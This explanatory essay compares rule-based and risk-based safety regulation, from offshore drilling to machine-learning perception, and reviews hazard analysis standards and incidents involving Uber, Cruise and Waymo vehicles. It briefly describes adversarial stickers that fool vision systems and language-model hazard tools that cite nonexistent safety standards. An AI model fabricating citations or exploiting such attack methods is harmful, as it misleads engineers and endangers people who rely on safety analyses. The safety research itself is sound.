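In April 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out while the Deepwater Horizon rig was drilling it, killing 11 people. Hopkins reports that the presidential commission criticised the prescriptive US regime at length and recommended a risk-based approach similar to North Sea safety cases. The regulator then adopted an industry standard that requires companies to analyse hazards and manage them systematically. Companies did not have to win approval for their analysis before starting work, and the regulator's director said the agency would carry out very few audits itself.

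A missing rule may have contributed to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout as much as excessive reliance on rules did. US regulations at the time did not require the pressure test that the crew misread, or say how to carry it out. The government made the test compulsory later that year. A clear limit for passing it might have helped the crew, who were looking for reasons to accept the result.

The US agency that regulated drilling safety also had a conflict of interest, because it leased the drilling areas and collected the revenue. Britain's energy department had similarly combined safety with licensing before Piper Alpha. BP, which operated the well, already had experience of safety cases in British waters. Paterson cites the legal scholar Rena Steinzor, who argued that this experience might even have contributed to BP's attitude to risk. He disagrees, but BP's involvement at least shows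 that a company can know how to prepare safety cases and still have a disaster elsewhere.

### Why accident statistics don't settle it

The presidential commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, the fatality rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety cases. The Gulf has hurricanes and thousands of mostly smaller installations, while the North Sea has rough winters and fewer, larger platforms. Countries also differ in which injuries they record and how strictly they enforce their rules.

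Leveson drew the opposite conclusion, writing that offshore oil had much higher accident rates than some industries without safety cases. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source for this. He recommends British figures instead, but they begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, so they can't show what it changed.

The number of deaths and injuries is also a poor guide to the risk of a disaster. Most occur in falls, lifting accidents and similar events, which have little to do with whether engineers understand how a well might blow out. On the day of the Macondo disaster, company executives were visiting the rig to celebrate seven years without a lost-time injury.

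Counting only disasters leaves too few cases. Suppose that under the old rules, a platform has a disaster once in 2,000 years, and that a new regime halves this risk. A country with 100 platforms then expects one disaster in 20 years under the old rules and 0.5 under the new ones. The chances of having none are

e^(−1) ≈ 37 per cent and e^(−0.5) ≈ 61 per cent.

Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be only about 1.6 times as likely under the better regime as under the old one. The country would need about 60 years without a disaster to reject the old rate at the usual 5 per cent level, and its platforms and regulations would have changed many times by then.

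Even a reliable difference in accident rates would reflect the whole regime, including training, maintenance, inspection and emergency response. A country could have fewer accidents because its crews control familiar hazards better, without being any better at finding new ones.

Decker's review for the British government found little empirical work that systematically compares goals with rules. In most of the examples, goals replaced rules, and he warns that the results mean little without an estimate of what would have happened under the other approach. His account of British workplace safety mostly favours goals, but he also reports that some firms produced long documents covering every conceivable risk, sometimes at the expense of controlling the more serious ones.

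Researchers can make better comparisons when the outcome is common. The economist Lori Bennear (2007) compared thousands of American factories and found that they cut their toxic releases more in states that required them to plan how to reduce pollution. This is evidence that compulsory planning can change what companies do, but the law already listed the chemicals, so the factories didn't have to discover a new danger.

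A 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that safety case regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some organisations had never before examined their operations so systematically. However, the review dealt with perceived benefits, and people who have spent months on a safety case may overestimate what they learned from it.

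## Machine learning failures and what each approach makes of them

Engineers designed most of the parts in reactors and oil platforms and can inspect them one by one. In a neural network, a training program adjusts a huge number of values until the answers are mostly right, and nobody decides what each value should do. This makes hazard (c), failing to detect a pedestrian in an unfamiliar posture, difficult for both compliance-based and risk-based processes.

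### Why nothing breaks

A mechanic who examined the car after it failed to brake for somebody crouching would find nothing to repair.

Engineers write down what an ordinary component should do, but the National Academies explain that the training examples serve as the specification for a learned component. If the examples show only people standing or walking, the developers have in effect specified a detector of standing and walking people, even if the whole team intends it to recognise someone who has fallen as well. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call this difference between what people intend and what they have specified a "semantic gap".

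The error is also systematic. A worn sensor may fail now and then, but a detector that doesn't recognise a certain posture will miss it again whenever the picture is the same. Until such a person appears, the problem stays invisible, and a good average can hide it. Suppose that 1 per cent of pedestrians are crouching or lying down, and that the detector misses all of them but only 5 per cent of everyone else. The overall miss rate is

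0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.06.

The detector would meet the SMIRK team's limit of 7 per cent if judged by that number alone. Most learning methods minimise the average error, which a rare posture hardly affects, so training encourages this pattern.

### Five ways machine learning fails

Learned components often perform worse when their inputs change after training, a change researchers call distribution shift. The National Academies give the example of a robot arm that became much less successful at grasping objects when the scene or the shape of its gripper changed. Performance can also drop when developers train a system in a simulator and then use it in the real world, or when cases that were rare in training become common.

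A network can also learn a shortcut, a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The usual test on data set aside from the same collection wouldn't expose the problem, because the bears in those images would be standing in snow too.

Errors reported with high confidence are more dangerous than those reported with low confidence, because the rest of the system acts on them. Suppose a component predicts a set of places where a pedestrian might go next, and reports a 99 per cent chance that the set includes the right one. If the set includes it only 90 per cent of the time, the prediction will be wrong ten times as often as the car's designers planned for. If the component reported its uncertainty accurately, the car could slow down and take more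 sensor readings.

Hostile inputs are inputs designed to cause an error. Researchers have used stickers to fool vision systems in the real world. On RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to such attacks, the best systems were right little more than 70 per cent of the time, according to the National Academies' 2025 report.

Finally, a system can become unsafe because its behaviour or its users' behaviour changes. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) examines a Dutch warning system for sepsis in premature babies. Doctors are supposed to make the final decision, but if a hospital requires them to act on every alarm, the software effectively makes it. Developers may also retrain a model without updating the safeguards around it, so a safety analysis that was once correct may no longer describe the system.

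### What happens to requirements, traceability and coverage

A compliance-based process for software depends on a complete written specification, and nobody has managed to write one for recognising a person. Developers can set a maximum error rate, but that doesn't specify which errors are acceptable. The National Academies recommend specifying how much training data a component needs and how the data must vary, for example in lighting and weather. This is more precise, but the specification will cover differences in people's posture only if somebody thinks to include them.

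Traceability fails for a related reason. A programmer can trace "brake if the time to collision is short" to a few lines of code, but nobody can point to the values in a neural network that correspond to "recognise a person who is sitting down", because the network doesn't store its abilities in separate places that match the requirements. Engineers can still trace the requirement to the training pictures meant to teach it, but this doesn't prove that the network learned it.

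Structural coverage provides little evidence that a neural network works correctly. Nagy and Sivapragasam doubted that a network could pass code-level analysis such as MC/DC, but in one respect it may pass too easily. The code that runs a network is mostly loops that multiply and add. Many networks also have a step that replaces negative results with zero, a decision that two tests can cover. Processing a single photograph would probably execute almost every line and take that decision both ways thousands of times. A tester could therefore report full coverage even if the network failed to detect any pedestrians.

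Mathematical proof isn't much help yet. Researchers can prove that certain small changes to an image's pixels won't change a network's answer, but the National Academies report that these methods don't scale to large networks. Developers therefore have to rely on testing.

Performance tests such as those in FMVSS 127 work better, because the tester measures what the car does and doesn't need to know how it does it. But a carmaker could, deliberately or not, train its detector on pictures of the official mannequins. The detector might then recognise the mannequins by some feature that real people lack, and the car would pass the test even if it detected real people poorly.

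### What happens to failure modes, rates and independence

FMEA works best when a system's parts have separate jobs and known ways of failing. The team can list the pedestrian detector as one part, but Salay and colleagues give it a single failure mode, a wrong output for some input, which doesn't identify the inputs to worry about. Dividing the network further doesn't help, because its layers don't have separate tasks that an engineer could describe and imagine going wrong.

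Failure rates cause trouble in a fault tree because a detector's rate depends on whom it meets. Take the detector with the 6 per cent miss rate to a road through orchards at harvest time, where 5 per cent of the people are crouching or lying down. Its miss rate rises to

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.10,

which is above the limit, although nothing in the car has changed. A pump's failure rate depends on its surroundings too, but engineers usually know which conditions wear out a pump.

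Independence is the assumption that fails most badly. A car takes many pictures as it approaches a pedestrian, so engineers might expect the detector to recognise the person in at least one of them. If it misses people in 5 per cent of images and the errors are independent, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, but for someone in a posture the detector never recognises, the chance is 1. A second detector would help only if it made different mistakes, and two networks trained on the same pictures may well make the same ones, much as the two wheel-speed sensors shared a connector.

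One remedy is a novelty detector, like the one in SMIRK, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. But the National Academies point out that networks tend to learn only the features they need for their task. If an input differs from the training data in a way that never varied during training, the network may represent it much as it represents familiar inputs, and the detector may not raise an alarm. A novelty detector can therefore miss the same unusual pedestrian as the main detector.

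Burton and McDermid conclude that FMEA and fault trees are no longer sufficient for automated driving and turn to STPA and related methods. With STPA, analysts can record that the computer does not brake because it wrongly classifies the road as clear, without knowing what causes the error, but they still have to work out when the error would occur. Sulaman's STPA of a similar braking system traced causes only as far as faulty sensors and signals.

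### ISO 21448 and its four areas

The central idea of ISO 21448, the car standard for functional insufficiencies, is the triggering condition, a circumstance that exposes a weakness in the system. Low sun shining into the camera is one example. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, here with examples for the braking system:

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A person walks across the road in daylight, and tests show that the car brakes | Low sun blinds the camera, and the engineers know about it |
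| **Unknown** | A person crosses with a ladder, which nobody has tested, but the car would brake | A person crouches to tie a shoe, the car would not brake, and nobody has found out |

Developers try to make both hazardous areas smaller. For a known hazard, they can improve the design or restrict when and where the system may operate, for example by switching it off when the sun is low. To find unknown hazards, they analyse the system for possible triggering conditions and test it in unfamiliar situations. Once they find a hazard, they can deal with it as a known one. Finally, they must argue that the remaining unknown hazards are sufficiently unlikely to cause harm.

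This describes hazard (c) much better than a list of broken parts does, but the last argument is difficult. Burton and McDermid note that the standard gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit for the unknown hazards that remain, and they expect some to remain in any complex system. Complicated combinations of the surroundings and the car's state are the hardest to find. Burton and McDermid want developers to build systems that can cope with surprises as well as the dangers already identified.

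Restricting the system's operation works only if the car can detect when it has left its operational design domain. If it uses a learned component to detect fog, that component will sometimes be wrong too.

In April 2024, specialists from several industries discussed these problems at a seminar in Germany. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports that participants found ISO 21448 notoriously ambiguous about how to judge machine learning. They also argued that a "safety metric" for a learned component is a contradiction, because safety belongs to the whole system. A detector with a 6 per cent miss rate might be acceptable in a car carrying its owner's luggage across a car park at two miles an hour, but terrible on a motorway.

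### A checklist inside a safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, combines the two approaches more openly than most standards. The developer writes a safety case, and the standard supplies a long list of topics the case should address, along with examples and common pitfalls. Some topics are compulsory. The developer may skip others after explaining why they don't apply.

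A prompt about pedestrians in unusual positions, for example, would require a developer who hadn't thought of them to show how the car handles them, and an assessor could reject a poor answer. Like a prescriptive rule, the prompt preserves what somebody else has learned, but the developer still has to work out what it means for this particular car. A prompt can't specify a hazard that its writers never thought of, although a broadly worded one may lead the developer to it. Developers can also treat the prompts as a formality, as people did with the Nimrod's safety case.

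AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is a method for building the part of the safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role in the system and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the component.
3. Show that the training and test data are suitable.
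4. Show that the developers trained the model appropriately.
5. Test the model independently against its requirements.
6. Show that it still works after the developers put it into the full system.

At each stage of AMLAS, the developers produce evidence and an argument. The SMIRK team followed AMLAS for its pedestrian detector and wrote the 7 per cent limit as one of the component requirements. AMLAS takes the system's hazards from an earlier analysis, so it misses any hazard that analysis missed.

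Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, describe another criticism of AMLAS. Its users break the claim that a system is sufficiently safe into smaller claims, for example that the data is sufficiently good and the model sufficiently correct. But how good the data has to be depends on how correct the model has to be, so users can't settle one claim without the other, and they lose much of the benefit of dividing the argument.

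ISO/PAS 8800, a car industry specification for AI, also makes a safety case the main product. It describes properties of AI systems that a developer can use in the safety argument. Wolny and colleagues explain that an assessor can then use UL 4600 to judge the complete case. They found a consensus among researchers that safety cases are the best available approach for AI, despite weak empirical evidence for them.

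### Learned software in aircraft

Aviation authorities have started with the easier cases. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA distinguishes learned software, whose behaviour is fixed before it enters service, from learning software, which keeps changing in use. Engineers can test learned software and install exactly the version that passed, but an aircraft with learning software might behave differently after testing. The FAA plans to gain experience with less critical uses before it considers more critical ones.

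The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes into more detail in its 2024 guidance, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them and leaves more independent ones for later. It introduces "learning assurance", which partly replaces the step from written requirements to code. The applicant defines the conditions in which the model will operate, shows that the data represents them, documents the training, and tests how well the model handles data it hasn't seen. In November 2025, EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work.

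Learning assurance is still largely compliance-based, with activities adapted to a new kind of component. It deals directly with gaps in data, which DO-178C was not designed to do. For hazard (c), the result would depend on whether the applicant included posture in the operating conditions.

### The EU AI Act's duty to look for risks

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out a form of hazard analysis. Throughout the system's life, they must identify and evaluate known and foreseeable risks, take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act also sets requirements for data quality, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and security.

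The duty covers only "foreseeable" hazards, so a provider does not break it by missing a hazard it could not reasonably have anticipated. With a new technology, it may be hard to say what a provider should have anticipated. The process has to continue after the product goes on sale, so the provider can't ignore a hazard once incidents have revealed it.

Whether a product falls under the duty can depend on whether an official European standard exists for it, which is unrelated to how dangerous it is. Wolny and colleagues give the example of a learned system that detects people near an industrial machine. The system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component and the law on machinery requires an outside body to assess it. If the system doesn't keep learning in use, the need for outside assessment can depend on whether such a standard exists. Two equally dangerous systems could therefore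 have different duties because a committee has finished the standard for one and not the other.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing safety laws cover. Cars and aircraft are largely regulated separately. Lawmakers have to take the Act's requirements into account when they update the approval rules for vehicles and aircraft, but the risk-management duty wouldn't apply directly to the braking system.

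Wolny and colleagues also complain that the Act contains no argument for why meeting all its requirements would make a system safe. Committees that write prescriptive standards leave out the same argument.

### A HAZOP for computer vision

One of the most useful trials of hazard analysis on this kind of technology examined the images rather than the network. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied guide words to everything that affects a camera image, including the light source, the air, the objects, the camera and the software. For instance, "more" applied to light might give glare, and "less" might leave an object too dark to see. Zendel and colleagues report that nine computer vision experts spent a year on the analysis and produced more than 900 entries.

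To test whether these hazards mattered, Zendel and colleagues then marked them in two popular collections of test images and ran six programs for stereo matching, which estimates distance by comparing the pictures from two cameras. They found that the programs did clearly worse at the marked hazards than on average. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017), a follow-up with five collections and nine programs, found that images with hazards also tended to be the difficult ones. It also lists test cases missing from all five collections.

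This is better evidence than a long list alone, because the programs' errors are a check independent of the experts' opinion. It shows that the experts named real difficulties, but not how many they missed, and the researchers could only check hazards that were already in the pictures. No second group of experts worked for a year without guide words, so it isn't clear how much HAZOP contributed. Stereo matching doesn't involve recognising people, so the trial is only indirect evidence about hazard (c).

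The team published its results as a checklist that anyone can use to assess a set of test images, so its risk-based analysis became a tool for compliance. A carmaker could use the checklist to notice that its test images contain no glare, without repeating the team's year of work.

### FMEA and STPA on image generators

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied FMEA and STPA to systems that generate images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such systems. The lead author then did both analyses on three activities: preparing the training data, combining the image model with other software, and using the finished product. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours.

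| Subject | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe commands (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the models | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The same person led both analyses and none of the lists was meant to be complete, so the equal totals don't mean that the methods are equally good. With both methods, the analysts noticed that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English words used by particular social groups, so the product would serve those groups badly. They found no earlier discussion of this problem. With STPA, they also considered how teams work together, and saw that the people responsible for safety might give the product team their filtering requirements too late.

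Both problems arise outside the network, and the researchers say they could find them without knowing how the image model works. They also say they couldn't easily divide the model itself into components or a control structure. The study therefore suggests that the older methods remain useful around a learned component, where people choose data and set thresholds, but it doesn't show that these methods can reveal what the component has learned.

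Rismani and colleagues were cautious in their claims. None of them had ten or more years of experience in safety engineering, and they could only compare their findings with published literature because most of the failures hadn't happened yet. A hazard missing from the literature may be new, or companies may know about it and not have disclosed it.

In their 2024 study, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon used STPA on the sepsis warning system, a learned controller for insulin pumps, and image generators. They had to adapt the method more than in the earlier study, to allow for software whose authority differs between hospitals and for models that change after retraining. The insulin controller fitted STPA best, because it issues definite commands. Developers of image generators had little insight into how the models work and little direct control over their output, so the analysis concentrated on the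 people and filters around the models.

### Language models as analysts

Hazard analysis is slow, so researchers have tried giving some of the work to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They have mainly tested whether the models' suggestions are correct, which is easier to measure than whether they are complete.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) reports a trial on an aircraft braking system from the STPA handbook. People supplied the first two steps of STPA, and a language model proposed unsafe commands and explanations for them. Reviewers rated 39 of 50 unsafe commands correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. They approved 49 of 50 explanations. The handbook is freely available online, so the model may have seen the example and its answers during training. An unpublished system would be a fairer test.

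In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), Hong, Timperley and Kästner used OpenAI's GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. With the model's help, they listed 20 groups of people whom the app might affect, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. They say they wouldn't otherwise have anticipated the hazard that the app might send people to ecologically sensitive areas or onto trails in dangerous conditions. Some of the other hazards, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are really missing features. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards, which suggests that a list of 50 may distract a team from the worst ones.

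Large language models produce weaker results without human help. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios made sense. The models mostly suggested procedures as safeguards, with few design changes. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, which used ChatGPT for an STPA of automatic emergency braking, found the tool unreliable by itself but potentially better than human experts when people designed the collaboration carefully. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tried a more structured workflow on a manufacturing example. The workflow took less of the experts' time than a workshop, but the resulting analysis was less complete than the experts' own.

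Language-model tools for hazard analysis can introduce hazards of their own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA to the team's own tool and found hazards such as citing a safety standard that doesn't exist or sending out a report before anyone has fixed its errors. The tool creates an empty entry for every combination of a command and STPA's four categories, and the model has to fill it in or explain why it doesn't apply. This keeps the model from skipping a combination, but the tool creates no entries for commands missing from the control diagram.

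Tests with models from five companies produced between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system. In another test, a strong pair of models rediscovered all eight of the team's rules for running such a tool, while a weaker pair rediscovered only three. Results from GPT-4o may therefore be a poor guide to how the best models of 2026 would perform. Tetteh and colleagues also report that one of their early successes disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings. Few of the other trials describe such a check.

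A more basic objection is that people may search less thoroughly after seeing a machine's list. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) describes four ways this could happen: the list shapes what engineers regard as relevant, they spend their time checking it instead of looking for gaps, they doubt findings that the machine didn't make, and managers shorten the schedule. He argues that these effects multiply together.

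With some invented numbers, suppose an engineer working alone would find 60 per cent of the hazards and the model 40 per cent, and that what one finds doesn't depend on what the other finds. If they work separately and combine their lists, they miss 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 per cent and find 76 per cent. Now suppose the engineer sees the model's list first, and each of the four effects reduces the engineer's own share by a fifth. It falls to 0.6 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 25 per cent, and together they find only

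1 − 0.75 × 0.6 = 55 per cent,

which is less than the engineer would have found alone.

Siddique's paper is theoretical, and nobody has measured these four effects in hazard analysis. His figure of 60 to 70 per cent for the share of effort engineers spend checking the draft is his own estimate. But Fischhoff and colleagues' experiment gives his argument some support, since people who saw a shortened fault tree underestimated what was missing. His main recommendation, that engineers finish their own analysis before they look at the model's, also takes little extra effort to follow.

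### How far the adaptations go

The National Academies' 2025 report is a useful check on all these methods because it doesn't promote any of them. The report concludes that today's learned components don't yet meet the standards for safety-critical systems, because the statistical assumptions behind them give too little weight to rare events. It also says that developers can't verify some of the necessary assumptions before a system enters service. For example, engineers test a novelty detector on novelties they already know, and then have to assume that future ones will be similar.

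If this is right, none of the adapted standards can eliminate ISO 21448's area of unknown hazards before release. The National Academies recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and requiring good performance in each, so that a high average can't hide a bad result for people who are crouching. They also want developers to keep looking for anything new once the system is in use, collect new data and retrain. That would help with hazard (c) once somebody noticed it, although each retraining could change how the detector performs on everyone else.

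They suggest that several teams write the requirements independently, and they regard good agreement as an important sign that the requirements are valid. This advice deserves more caution, because two teams can agree closely when both have found the obvious hazards, as the capture-recapture example with 100 hazards showed. With a pedestrian detector, for example, every team will probably remember darkness and rain.

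No trial has compared these methods across all the failure types, so the following table is a judgement based on how each method works and on the trials above.

| Failure type | Fixed requirements and tests | FMEA and fault trees | HAZOP and STPA | Methods adapted to machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the input data | Find it only if the tests include the new conditions | Weak, because the failure rate changes with the conditions | Can lead a team to ask what will differ in service | Tests by scenario and monitoring in service can find it |
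| Shortcut features | Miss it if the test data contains the same shortcut | Usually leave it inside "wrong output" | Usually do the same | Tests with changed backgrounds can expose it |
| Confident error | Can set a limit, but only for the conditions tested | Misleading if analysts assume that errors are independent | Can show what happens when the system acts on a false belief | Developers can measure confidence against results in each scenario |
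| Hostile inputs | Cover attacks that somebody has already listed | Can include an attacker as a cause | Can include an attacker, but don't show which inputs would work | Automated searches can find new attacks |
| Changes after retraining | Good for repeating old tests, weak on new behaviour | Become outdated unless the team repeats them | Can include the developers and their updates | A safety case can require new evidence after each update |
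| People's reliance on the system | Rarely test it | Can list single human errors | Good at describing users' mistaken beliefs | Monitoring in service can reveal it, sometimes only after harm |

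## Driverless cars and medical AI in service

Driverless cars and AI-based medical devices have been in use long enough to reveal hazards that nobody dealt with properly before release. For each hazard, it matters whether a rule covered it, whether a hazard analysis had listed it, and who noticed it first.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The sensors picked up the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left plenty of time to stop. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her:

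| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
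| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the woman had been, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. Instead, it predicted her path from what objects of the new class usually do. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane usually continues along it, and the software treated unknown objects as stationary. It could use a person's measured movement to predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

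Uber had also added a one-second delay before emergency braking, because it was worried about false alarms. This was a precaution against ghost braking, and it made the failure to recognise a pedestrian more dangerous. When the software finally predicted a collision, the car was travelling at 43 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22 metres from her. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. It no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph. Immediate braking at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have reduced the impact speed to

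√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or 18 mph. The real reduction would have been smaller, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up.

No federal standard covered automated driving, and Arizona didn't require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car. But people at Uber knew that pedestrians might cross outside crosswalks. The company trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, but Uber hadn't designed its software to account for jaywalkers.

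The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by a television show she had been streaming on her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Uber's test division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The previous autumn, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking because the radars could interfere with each other. That braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

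The crash is poor evidence about how well hazard analysis works, because Uber had done so little of it. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and to account for jaywalking. In the company's own simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman.

### The Cruise car that moved off again

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped. Almost immediately, it started moving again and dragged her for about 20 feet.

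The car moved because of a safety feature. Cruise's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was supposed to pull over out of traffic and reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software didn't track them. An engineering firm that Cruise hired found no hardware or software failure, so the crash is a clear case of functional insufficiency.

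*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from that firm's report. The car could have avoided hitting her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. A few seconds earlier, it had accelerated towards her while she was in the crosswalk in front of it, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Koopman thinks this may have broken a California rule that requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. Obeying the rule might have prevented or softened the first impact, but the rule doesn't cover what a car should do when somebody is underneath it.

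Cruise had its own safety case process, but its outside investigators didn't examine safety engineering, so their reports don't settle whether a hazard analysis had identified the danger. Cruise staff, judging how likely one scenario was, called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unusual, but the hazard of driving off with a person under the car is easy to state and doesn't require a second vehicle. An analyst using STPA would have started with the command "pull over" and had to ask when it is unsafe. One fairly obvious answer is "when someone is under the car".

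Koopman often criticizes the industry and is the main author of UL 4600, the safety case standard for autonomous vehicles, so he has an interest in showing that more careful safety engineering was needed. However, most of his facts come from reports that Cruise commissioned.

Cruise's remote staff saw the dragging on video within seconds, but the car was already moving. More than 100 employees knew by the next morning, yet the company's first report to NHTSA left the dragging out. A law firm that Cruise hired investigated, and the company later filed the firm's report with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). The report describes a meeting at which city officials noticed the second movement on the video and had it replayed several times. The firm concluded that employees had meant to disclose the dragging by showing the full video, but that connection problems probably kept some regulators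 from seeing it clearly.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles for a software change that would have kept the car still after the collision.

### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a driverless Waymo taxi going around a stopped school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation because of the news coverage. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 such cases since the start of the school year. The district wrote in a letter, quoted by The Robot Report, that one car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it.

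Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its signals, so a clear rule covered the hazard. But the rule is for drivers, and no federal test checks whether an automated car follows it. Such a test would be easy to design because it needs only a closed road and a bus with flashing lights.

The hazard wasn't new either. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) had listed a crash in which a car with driving automation switched on injured a child getting off a school bus. A later incident showed that Waymo's engineers had also thought about school buses.

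Waymo traced its cars' illegal passing of school buses to software that let them slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. It had updated the whole fleet by 17 November. Three days later, the Austin school district wrote that there had been five more cases that month, although Waymo had said it had already deployed updates (CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*). The district asked Waymo to suspend service around schools. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company refused because it believed the fix was good enough. In December, Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles for the software update, which it had already installed.

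The recall didn't end the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children on the morning of 12 January. The car then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The district reported another case two days later.

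The question shows that Waymo had identified the hazard and added a human check. Here the check made things worse, because the car had already stopped. An analysis that treats the remote agent as a reliable safeguard would miss this, just as Boeing's analysis of MCAS didn't account for pilots reacting differently than Boeing had assumed.

Waymo's chief safety officer said that none of the incidents involved a collision and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). He may be right, since five human drivers passed the same bus on 12 January. But calculating a rate from the 19 cases would require counting how many stopped buses the cars met, and a proper comparison would require the same count for human drivers.

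By March 2026, the NTSB was investigating the school bus cases and, separately, a Waymo car that had hit a pedestrian, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report on the bus cases to take one to two years.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

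California drivers have to treat a dark signal as a stop sign, and Waymo had designed its cars to do the same. The company said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many requests arrived at once that day that the answers came too slowly. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller.

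This can happen quickly. In an invented example, 800 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes two minutes. Three people can handle the resulting 80 requests an hour. If a power cut makes each car ask every half hour, there are 1,600 requests an hour, and the company needs at least 54 people. Each car still behaves as designed, so a test of one car at one dark signal would not reveal the staff shortage.

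The failure resembles that of the connector shared by both wheel-speed sensors in the fault tree. The remote staff were a backup for every car, and one event made all the cars need them at once. Koopman and Widen, both outsiders, had come close to predicting this more than a year before. They described an earlier incident in which concert crowds overloaded the mobile network and stranded a group of robotaxis, and they asked what a power cut affecting traffic signals would do.

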